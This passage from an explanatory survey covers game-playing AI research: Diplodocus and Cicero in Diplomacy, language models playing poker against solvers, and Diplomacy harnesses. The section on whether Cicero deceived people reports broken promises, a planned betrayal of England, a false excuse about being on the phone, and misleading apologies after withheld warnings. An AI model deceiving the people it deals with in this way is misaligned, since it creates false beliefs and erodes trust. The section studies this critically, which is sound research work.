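Here *u* is the player's expected score given the others' strategies, and τ is a strategy that imitates people. KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, as in magnetic mirror descent, but the reference is human play instead of equal probabilities. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The player imitates people when λ is very large and maximizes only its expected score when λ is zero.

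With the other players' strategies fixed, the player's best strategy is to choose each action *a* with probability proportional to τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score. Suppose people in some position support their ally 90 percent of the time and attack the ally 10 percent of the time, and attacking would raise the player's expected score by 5 percentage points. The player then attacks about 15 percent of the time if λ is 0.1 and 94 percent of the time if λ is 0.01.

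Some people play more carefully than others, so Bakhtin and colleagues had each player draw λ, the strength of the penalty for departing from human-like play, at random from several values. During a game, their program, Diplodocus, usually models the other players with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but chooses its own orders with 0.0001. It thus predicts roughly human behavior from the others and responds with nearly the highest-scoring action it can find. On the first turn it uses a stronger penalty, so that its openings look more like people's.

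The researchers proved that in two-player zero-sum games, strategies trained this way converge to the single equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. With seven players, they could prove only that a player's total regret grows slowly.

They then tested programs in two settings. In the first, they drew all seven players at random from a collection of programs. In the second, one program played six people. The table gives average scores as a percentage of a win, where an average player gets 14.3%. The standard error is 1 point in games among programs and 3 or 4 points in games with people.

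| Program | How it chooses moves | Among programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with weaker penalties | 29 | 26 |
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with stronger penalties | 28 | 27 |
| DNVI-NPU | self-play that keeps the human-trained proposals during training | 20 | not tested |
| BRBot | best response to a model of human play | 18 | 23 |
| DNVI | self-play starting from human-trained networks | 15 | not tested |
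| HedgeBot | human-trained networks plus search | 14 | not tested |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | 13 | 13 |
| FPPI-2 | Anthony and colleagues' method | 9 | not tested |
| SearchBot | Gray and colleagues' program | 7 | not tested |
| SL | imitation only | 6 | not tested |

The self-play programs scored higher the more human play influenced their training. Starting from human-trained networks helped DNVI only slightly, because it still drifted away from human conventions. Scores were highest when the penalty for departing from human play applied throughout training. In about 630 human games that the researchers had set aside, Diplodocus-High kept predicting people's moves well as its own play improved, while DORA and DNVI got worse at it.

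The bottom three programs are harder to compare with the rest because they use older networks. HedgeBot is similar to SearchBot but has a newer network and a different equilibrium algorithm, and it scored twice as high as SearchBot. Some of Diplodocus's lead over the 2020 programs therefore comes from better networks.

The human tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. They knew each game included one program, but not which player it was. The organizers paid them by the hour so that nobody could earn more by colluding. Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games. BRBot ranked sixth and DORA 32nd.

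Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even than BRBot. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is less than one standard error of the difference. The evidence that Diplodocus-High is better than DORA is much stronger, since DORA scored less than half as much over the same number of games. Three experts also judged the programs' play without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like as a partner.

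*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of Diplodocus's style by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built mostly fleets and left its border with France weak. Experienced players avoid this because a French attack would be disastrous. Most people playing France didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy.

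In another game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centers, normally an act of war, but then repeatedly supported Austrian units that needed no help. When Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and lowered his guard, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

The penalty for unusual play did not make Diplodocus play like an average person. Its opening as Germany works because French players tend to react in a particular way, and a French player who chose the best response could punish it. A strategy that scores well among people can therefore do very poorly in a worst-case test.

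### How Cicero combined planning and conversation

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game, including exchanging messages with other players. Its language model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on text from the internet, then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games of Diplomacy.

A language model alone can write plausible messages, but it is easy to trick. In Meta AI's example, a player tells Cicero they are glad it has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so a program that only imitates people might leave Paris even if that were a terrible move.

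Cicero therefore uses a separate planner to choose its actions. For each opponent, a network trained on human games predicts what Cicero and that opponent will do, given the board and their conversation so far. The planner then uses piKL to adjust this prediction. If a player has promised something that would badly hurt their own position, piKL lowers the predicted probability that they will do it. Cicero doesn't directly predict whether a message is a lie.

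The planner next chooses Cicero's own orders by picking the action with the highest value of *u* + λ × log τ, where τ is the probability that a person would choose that action after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. If people would choose one action a hundredth as often as another, Cicero prefers the rarer action only when its *u* is higher by more than about 1.4% of a win.

Cicero's language model writes each message from an "intent", which consists of the orders Cicero plans for itself and the orders for the recipient that would help Cicero most, chosen from those the recipient is likely to accept. Cicero recalculates the intents after every message it sends or receives.

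Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will retreat and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defenses in place. If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two important provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet and keeps the provinces guarded.

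To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers needed to know the plan behind each message in the human games. A player's eventual orders were unreliable evidence of that plan, because the player might have lied or changed their mind. The team therefore trained another model to infer plans from conversations, using only cases where the players appeared to be truthful. They labeled all the messages with this second model's predictions, so the language model learned to write as though each message honestly reflected a plan.

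Experts checked unfiltered messages from 126 situations. A model given the board state and an intent wrote messages that fit the plan 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a model given neither. The experts rated 37 percent of the first model's messages, and 21 percent of the second's, as notably better than an average player's.

Several filters then removed bad messages. One set of classifiers caught 83 percent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter rejected about two-thirds of the messages that didn't match the intent. Cicero also used a filter to reject messages likely to hurt its position, for example by revealing an attack to its victim.

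### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It faced 82 people, and its average score was 25.8 percent, with a win counting as 100 percent. This put it in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

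Cicero averaged 25.8 percent, 1.8 times the 14.3 percent of an average player. Meta AI summarizes this as more than twice the average score of Cicero's opponents, which was 12.4 percent. The opponents' average adds no information, because the scores in each game sum to 100 percent, so the six opponents must average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4.

Cicero's average score is reported to a decimal place, but its standard error is probably 4 or 5 points, since Diplodocus's average over 50 games had a standard error of 4. Cicero was almost certainly above average for this league, but 40 games are too few to show whether it was better than the strongest few players.

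The league's site tells users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell players which games included Cicero until the study was over. No player voiced suspicion of a program in messages during the games, although one wondered afterward whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short time limit may have helped Cicero avoid detection, because people in a hurry also contradict themselves. They suggest that longer negotiations would be a harder test.

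The league did not show how much Cicero's messages contributed to its score, because Cicero sent messages in every game. Diplodocus had averaged 26 to 27 percent without sending any. The players and settings were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that Cicero's messages were useless, but it shows that an agent can reach a similar score without conversation.

### Strong tactics, weaker persuasion

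Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined the two abilities separately. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played only copies of itself. In each game, three copies could communicate and four were silent. Those three sent ordinary messages in a third of the games, only messages about moves in another third, and random messages from old human games in the rest.

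The kind of message made almost no difference. Messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centers than random ones, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centers. This suggests that Cicero doesn't need conversation to coordinate with copies of itself, which already plan the same way. It is weaker evidence about games with people, who might turn against a player whose messages make no sense.

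The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people each and Cicero in all the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 59 percent of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. With those odds, it would win 20 or more games in only about one of 100 such experiments.

Cicero finished with more centers on average than the human players in all seven roles, but the gap varied. It averaged 7.9 centers as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, and 4.1 as Italy, compared with 3.9. Some roles came up only a few times, so the individual averages are uncertain.

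To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before talking to anyone. They counted a person as persuaded if another player then suggested an order that wasn't in the plan and the person submitted it. For Cicero's plans, they used the intents it had already calculated.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
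| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each made suggestions in roughly 8 percent of their messages, but people were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Some of these successes may be coincidences, since a player could have found the suggested move on their own, and this would affect both success rates.

A more serious complication is that the players knew programs were taking part. They became good at recognizing Cicero and may have ignored some of its suggestions because they came from a program. The experiment therefore shows that Cicero was less persuasive than people when players suspected it was a machine, but not how persuasive it was in the anonymous league. Even so, Cicero could win regularly while persuading people only half as often as other people did.

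### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues said that Cicero's planner had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. The design gives some support to the claim of honesty, because Cicero's messages described the orders it intended to give that turn, even though this could reveal its plans to an enemy. Zijlstra explains that the reason was strategic, since players are less likely to trust someone they have caught lying.

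Mike Lewis, a member of Meta's team, said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes this statement and disputes it using records of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

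In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. On another occasion, after a technical failure kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

When the paper came out in the journal *Patterns*, Park told Courthouse News that Meta's AI had become "a master of deception". His team argues that Cicero's promise to England was premeditated, because Cicero had already made the plan with Germany.

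Cicero's design suggests another explanation for its broken promises. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn, while a model that imitated people supplied its intentions for later turns. Its promises about later turns were therefore guesses about what a person would plan. Only the small λ term in its choice of orders tied Cicero to a promise when the time came, and a gain of a percentage point or two could outweigh that term. A transcript can show that Cicero misled England, but not that it planned the deception over several turns.

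Park and colleagues define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in others in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, which doesn't require such a plan. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether Cicero planned to betray England or made a promise and then chose its next move without taking the promise into account.

Zijlstra reports that when Cicero planned to attack a player, its language model wrote honest messages about the attack. The filter rejected them all because they would have hurt Cicero's position, so the player received nothing. On the next turn, Cicero often apologized for not having seen the player's message in time and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. The language model had presumably picked up this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. Players often believed the excuse and kept working with Cicero.

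No part of the system had to plan this deception. The honesty checks compared messages with Cicero's upcoming orders, which an excuse about the past doesn't contradict.

Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero sometimes misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this by using software to compare players' final orders with what they had said they would do. Cicero broke commitments it made in 0.76 percent of its messages to people, while people broke commitments they made in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to each other. These numbers are rough, because only about half the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed about 30 percent of the real ones. It also couldn't detect false offers of alliance, strategic silences or false excuses, the last two of which Zijlstra describes.

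Human players marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of other people's. But they were poor at spotting lies, and caught only 5 of the 45 that people admitted telling one another. They also lied more often to Cicero than to other people, in about 5 percent of messages compared with 2 percent, perhaps because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

Cicero's statements about its orders for the current turn can fairly be called "largely honest". The stronger claim that it would never "intentionally" backstab is hard to reconcile with the attack on Russia, unless the word excludes betrayals that result from a new calculation. Calling Cicero a master of deception also goes too far, because it seems to have broken its word less often than the people it played.

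### What goes into a Diplomacy rank

A player's rank in Diplomacy depends on how well they plan tactics, predict other players, gain their trust, and converse. A program can be much better at some of these than others. DORA had superhuman tactics in the two-player game but finished 32nd among people, whose behavior it couldn't predict. Diplodocus predicted people well and could win their trust through its orders alone.

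The value of trust in Diplomacy depends on whether players meet again. In the tournament and the league, players were anonymous during games, so a betrayed player couldn't easily avoid the same opponent next time. Zijlstra found that Cicero's excuse worked less well when it was repeated to the same player. A program with the same tactics might rank lower in a league where players could see each other's names and remembered past games.

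To find out what conversation adds, researchers would need to enter the same planner in the same human league with and without its messages. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* instead removed free conversation. Its programs proposed joint plans to each other through a fixed protocol that treated agreements as binding contracts. This lets researchers study the value of coordination without also testing whether a program can write convincing English or keep its word.

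Luck and the power a player is given also affect scores. In 40 games, a player gets each of the seven powers only about six times, and some powers are much stronger than others. The Elo ratings in the Diplodocus tournament corrected for this, but a simple average score does not.

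## Language models at poker

The poker programs described so far can only play poker. General-purpose language models learned from huge collections of text, including strategy books and forum discussions, and can explain pot odds and bluffing fluently. They can score well at poker by working out good play unaided, recalling published theory, or consulting a solver, a program that computes equilibrium strategies. Many tests measure a mix of these abilities.

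### Five thousand hands against a near-equilibrium agent

In March 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* reported how well language models play poker without a calculator or other tools. GTO, or "game-theory optimal", is poker players' term for equilibrium play, and GTO Wizard is a company that sells poker training. Each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against the company's own agent, GTO Wizard AI, which computes its strategy during play and doesn't adapt to its opponent. Both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds. The model received a text description of the hand so far and replied with an action and a sentence or two of reasoning.

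The table shows some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The company calculated the adjusted win rates with AIVAT, the luck-removal method described earlier.

| Player | Adjusted win rate | Standard error | Chips actually won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
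| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Random actions | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead in chips. GPT-5.4's apparent win rate was almost six times that of a strong professional, but after adjustment for luck, both models had clearly lost. The adjusted scores of the top three are too close to rank them.

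GPT-4 lost twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. OpenAI's models improved from −136 to −16 in under three years. Much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning before acting, because GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without reasoning as with it.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested GPT-5.5 against the same agent in April and May. Unaided, it lost 13.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5, which is too close to GPT-5.3's result to show progress. In June, GTO Wizard still reported on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no language model had won. But even a perfect player would only break even on average against an exact equilibrium strategy, so a score near zero would already be an achievement. Developers have since released stronger models, which these scores don't cover.

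GTO Wizard AI is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how close it is to equilibrium. The main published evidence is a 2022 match in which it beat Slumbot, the competition program discussed earlier, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Models may have faced different versions of the agent, which the leaderboard records, so scores from different dates may not be strictly comparable.

### Misread cards and predictable play

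Some of the models' losses come from misreading cards. In about 2 percent of hands, GPT-5.3 misjudged whether two cards were of the same suit, and the error affected its later decisions in the hand. Older models made worse mistakes. When the public cards were 2, 6, 5, 5 and 5, GPT-4 announced five of a kind and expected the hand to end in a draw.

The benchmark's developers think these errors explain part of the gap between the models and their agent. For GPT-5.3, that part is probably small. It loses 16 big blinds per 100 hands and misreads two of those hands, so each misreading would have to lose it 8 big blinds to explain the whole gap, but whether two cards share a suit seldom matters that much.

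The developers also found that the models randomize too little. When the opponent opens with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraises only with its very best hands and calls with almost all the rest. An opponent who notices this can fold any mediocre hand when GPT-5.3 reraises. The models appear to look for the best action with the cards they hold, without accounting for which other hands they would play the same way.

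### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* distinguishes two kinds of error. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never takes in that situation and that loses chips even to an equilibrium opponent, such as folding the King in Kuhn poker. A frequency mistake is taking an action too often or too rarely when equilibrium play sometimes takes it. Never bluffing with the Jack in the same game is one example, and it does not reduce a player's average winnings against an equilibrium opponent.

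Because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, the benchmark detects only value mistakes, as its developers acknowledge. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is therefore a lower bound on its exploitability, which could be far higher. Slumbot, for example, lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, but Local Best Response, the worst-case test described earlier, won about 400 bb/100 from the 2016 version of Slumbot. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 likewise shows that models make fewer or smaller value mistakes, but doesn't show that they have become less predictable.

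The benchmark's instructions may also encourage predictable play. They describe the opponent as a solver approximating an equilibrium, and the model's only goal as winning as much as possible from it. A true equilibrium opponent wouldn't punish wrong frequencies, so a model that understood its instructions perfectly would have no reason to randomize. The lack of mixing makes the models exploitable, but it doesn't prove that they can't mix.

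*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests this ability more directly, with a version of matching pennies whose unequal payoffs move the equilibrium away from half heads and half tails. The models could use a randomizing device. The paper splits each model's replies into two halves, finds the opponent's best choice against one half, and measures how much that choice earns against the other, which keeps the opponent from profiting from patterns that arose by chance. The opponent earned about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

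The device helped, but models did not always use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions in one setting and only 7 percent in two others. So at least some models can come close to the right mix of actions in a very simple game, while others play in a way that an opponent can exploit, even when they have the device.

One reason may be the models' training text. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that records of human play mostly show one action per situation, not the probabilities behind it. Solvers produce probabilities but don't explain them. A model can therefore learn the vocabulary of balanced play without learning how often to take each action.

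Mixing is hard to measure in full poker because the same situation rarely comes up twice. *Poker Arena* (2026) groups a model's decisions by betting round and position, then calculates the share of decisions in each group that were not the most common action. It estimates that equilibrium strategies typically score between 0.35 and 0.55. But the grouping doesn't account for the player's cards. A player who always raises the best tenth of hands, calls with the next 60 percent and folds the rest would score 0.40, even though an opponent who knew the rule could tell that every raise meant a hand in the best tenth. The measure detects players who do the same thing with every hand, but it could miss the fault found in GPT-5.3.

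In small games, it is possible to calculate a player's exploitability exactly, meaning how much it would lose on average to the best possible counter-strategy. The AI company Softmax runs a poker ladder that does this for AI players in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and uses paired deals to reduce the effect of luck in the no-limit games.

### Language models against one another

Opponents that learn from earlier hands could punish frequency mistakes, and Google tried to include such learning when it added poker to its Game Arena platform. Kelly announced a three-day knockout in February 2026 for the top eight models on the platform's poker leaderboard. *Game Arena* (2026), the paper about the platform, describes heads-up no-limit hold'em in which players start each hand with 100 big blinds and have up to an hour for each action. Models could use the history of earlier hands to adapt to an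 opponent. Their instructions were to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit the other player. The researchers reasoned that without such instructions, a model might play cautiously to protect its chips, or play to entertain.

The platform dealt different models the same sequences of cards to reduce the effect of luck. It also used far more hands than earlier events, 900,000 according to the title of an interview by Liv Boeree, a poker professional who commentated on the tournament. Big Al (2026) quotes that title in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*.

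Even that many hands may not separate models of similar strength. If only the eight finalists had shared the hands equally, each would have played 225,000. Burch and colleagues found a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand for stacks of this size, which would give each model's win rate a standard error of 2.7 bb/100. The gap between two models would then have to be almost 8 bb/100 to be statistically significant. Reusing the cards lowers this threshold, while sharing the hands among more models raises it. A knockout is weaker evidence than the leaderboard because one unlucky match can eliminate a model.

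Earlier events were much smaller. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes PokerBattle, a five-day contest among nine models with blinds of $10 and $20. OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691 over roughly 3,800 hands, or about 48 big blinds per 100 hands. If results varied as much per hand as in the main Pluribus experiment, the standard error would be about 14 big blinds per 100 hands. The profit was therefore probably not all luck, though the winner among nine players probably had more luck than most.

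Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play one another over 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first, but models with very different styles did well.

Rankings of this kind depend on who takes part, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. A fixed near-equilibrium opponent gives every model the same test but doesn't exploit predictable play, whereas other models can exploit it only if they detect it.

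### Adding a solver

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested eight language models without tools. The models played Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em against four programs, playing 100 games against each. The researchers dealt 50 sets of cards and used each one twice, with the positions swapped.

All eight models lost to CFR+ in Leduc, by 8 to 114 chips, and to Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR, in limit hold'em. Some of the larger models beat weaker learned programs. But 100 games is a small sample when a single hand of Leduc can be worth up to 14 chips, so the 8-chip losses by GPT-4o and o4-mini could easily be chance. The models are also older and mostly smaller than those GTO Wizard tested.

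Dai and colleagues then read the models' reasoning and identified three faults:

- **Relying on rules of thumb.** Models judged hands by surface features or loose analogies instead of considering what the opponent might hold.
- **Getting facts wrong.** GPT-4o called a King and a 10 weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60 percent chance of winning.
- **Not acting on their own reasoning.** Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, correctly concluded that it should fold a 10 and a 3, then raised.

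Another language model scored 20 samples of each model's reasoning in each game, rating each fault from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). Scores for acting on stated reasoning were fairly high, from 1.53 to 1.88, but scores for factual accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 1.73. Misjudging the situation therefore seems to have been the more serious problem, at least for the weakest models.

The researchers tried to correct these faults by training a model on about 5,000 examples of equilibrium actions with written explanations, then rewarding it for choosing actions with low regret. Its explanations sounded more professional, but it still could not compete with the traditional programs.

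Next, they taught the model to query a solver. A single query returned the solver's recommended action, the hand's chance of winning and the hands each player was likely to hold. The resulting system, ToolPoker, played better than the earlier methods and gave more accurate explanations. This shows that a language model can learn when and how to use a solver, but ToolPoker plays well mainly because of the solver. Its score therefore doesn't measure the same skill as an unaided model's score.

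In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs instead of playing hands themselves. The programs competed in a six-player tournament, and Claude 4 Sonnet's came first. The test combines poker strategy with software engineering.

### Adding written expertise

PokerSkill gives a language model expert advice instead of a solver. Before each decision, ordinary code sorts the hand into one of 23 classes and matches the betting to one of about 60 patterns. It then adds the relevant advice, written by experienced players, to the model's instructions. For the first betting round, the advice includes tables of how often to take each action with each hand.

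The code also gives each hand a budget for betting and another for calling. Every bet uses up some of the budget, larger bets use more, and the model may choose only actions that the remaining budget allows. For example, a player whose hand pairs the highest public card can typically bet in two of the last three rounds and call in all three, while one with a middle pair can only call in one or two.

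Li and colleagues tested this system against GTO Wizard AI over at least 5,000 hands per model. The table gives adjusted win rates in bb/100, with one standard error.

| Player | Unaided | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules alone, with no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

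The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did clearly better than either. The evidence that the Claude models add anything to the rules is weak, because their scores with PokerSkill are less than two standard errors above the score for the rules alone. The rules-only version always took the first action on the list, although the list is not ranked by quality. A better way of choosing from the list might have narrowed the gap without any language model.

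Li and colleagues believe that models know the right principles but often apply the wrong one to a particular decision. The improvement fits this explanation, but the code also reads the cards for the model, which may have caused the improvement instead. In one unaided hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a 7 and a 4 when the public cards were 5, 4, 3, 4 and 3. This gave it a full house, but it described its hand as a King and a Queen with no pair. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the correct reading of its cards without any strategic advice.

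The paper calls PokerSkill "solver-free", which means only that it doesn't run a solver during play. The experts who wrote the advice had studied solvers for years, and their opening tables reflect that work. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow detailed expert guidance, not that it could have worked out the strategy itself.

### Question sets and recall

Researchers can also ask a model what to do in a fixed set of situations and compare its answers with a solver's. PokerBench, for example, contains 11,000 solved decisions. Such tests take little compute, and luck with the cards doesn't affect the scores, but *GTO Wizard Benchmark* criticizes PokerBench for using hand-picked situations that don't cover the full range of the game. Later models may also have trained on the published questions and answers, which makes them more likely to recall an answer than to work it out.

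A test with one correct answer per question also rewards predictable play. Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises with a certain hand 70 percent of the time and calls otherwise, but the test counts only raising as correct. A model that always raises gets full marks, while a model that follows the equilibrium strategy scores 70 percent on average.

How often a model agrees with an expert can also be a poor guide to how much it wins. In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a small language model on 320,000 decisions from Maugin's own professional games, then trained it further on solver output. On a separate set of Maugin's hands, the second stage lowered exact agreement with his choices from 80 to 79 percent. Yet over 10,000 hands, the new version beat the old one by 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95 percent margin of error of 7.2.

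The first version also learned to go all-in often, because players in its training games started with 25 big blinds, where going all-in is often correct. When Maugin and Cazenave tested it against Slumbot with 200 big blinds, it went all-in far too often and lost heavily. They added a rule that replaced each all-in bet with a smaller one, and the model then won by 13.4 bb/100, with a margin of error of 12.9. Questions drawn from the training games could not have revealed that the model went all-in too often with larger stacks.

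## Language models in Diplomacy and Werewolf

Unlike poker players, who can mislead opponents only by betting, players of Diplomacy and Werewolf also talk to each other, and much depends on whether the others believe them. Researchers therefore use these games to study negotiation, persuasion and deceit in general-purpose language models. Win rates are the simplest measure, but they also reflect tactical skill, as Cicero's did, so some studies check whether a message changed another player's mind or whether a player kept its promises.

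### Putting the board into text

Cicero needed a planner and a language model trained on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presented a harness (software that connects a model to a game) that lets any language model play full Diplomacy without special training.

The harness describes the board in words. For an Italian army in Venice, it lists the adjacent territories, the Austrian fleet in neighboring Trieste, the route to the Austrian army in Vienna, and the nearest supply centers that Italy doesn't control. The harness also gives the model its legal orders, recent messages, a private diary and its own ratings of the other players, from enemy to ally. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again. If that fails too, the unit holds, meaning it stays where it is.

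In the benchmark, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score is the number of years survived plus the number of centers held, with a bonus for winning early. Judging by the published scores, years appear to be counted from 1900, so a France that survives to 1925 with only its three original centers would get 28 points.

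The paper mentions 13 models but reports scores for 12. The table lists each score next to the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
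| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but can't rank the top six. Duffy and colleagues say that scores rise with model size and general ability. The correlation between scores and Chatbot Arena ratings is 0.65, so the ratings account for about 42 percent of the variation in scores. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating of the 12 models, yet it scored higher than Qwen3-235B, which has more than three times as many total parameters.

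### How much the harness contributes

Weaker models tended to hold far too often. With the original instructions, 58.9 percent of Mistral-Small's orders were holds. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times. In the first version, they told the model to support its own attacks before anything else, which cut holds to 45.8 percent. In the second, they said that nearly every hold wasted a turn, and holds fell to 40.8 percent. In the third, they claimed that holding had a zero percent win rate and required the model to name the centers it would capture, which cut holds to 24.1 percent.

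With the third version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, compared with three of ten before. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2 percent of the time. The strategic advice changed but the model did not, much as in the PokerSkill experiment. The advice isn't always right, since a unit sometimes has to hold to defend a center, but it corrected this model's main fault.

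Each of three smaller changes also raised the share of orders that succeeded. The researchers repeated the legal moves in a short list, explained support orders with 12 examples, and left out the record of past orders, which models tended to copy. The explanation of support orders, however, mostly improved ordinary moves.

The benchmark itself used simpler instructions to avoid steering the models, but even these told each player to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. All the models received the same text, so the comparison was fair in that sense. The ranking can still depend on the text, because small models gained the most from better instructions. A different harness might narrow the gaps or reorder the models, and the time limit may hurt models that reason slowly. Running every model in several harnesses would show how stable the ranking is.

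### What conversation adds

Duffy and colleagues also had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages. In these games o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when they could talk. They suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it reluctant to attack them. That is possible, but the difference between the two leads could easily be chance, since the reported p-values imply that it is smaller than its standard error.

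*So Long Sucker* (2026) compared games played with and without talking more fully. It used the 1950 four-player game of the same name, which players can win only by eventually betraying an ally. The table gives win rates for two of the four models, and an average player would win 25 percent of games.

| Model | Short games, silent | Short games, talking | Long games, silent | Long games, talking |
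|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |

The post attributes GPT-OSS's fall from 67 to 10 percent to the greater complexity of long games, but the first figure comes from silent games and the second from games with conversation. When only one condition changed, conversation added 20 to 26 points to Gemini's win rate, and longer games added 55 to 61. Most of Gemini's advantage in long games was therefore already present in silent games. The rates for long games are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests that few were played.

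Models may also talk a great deal but agree on little. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, players sent 1,804 free messages but accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers. This doesn't show that they negotiate badly, because peace ends the game as a draw worth 1 point, while a win is worth 3. If a loss is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one third, so in an even match both players would be right to refuse.

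### Replaying a single turn

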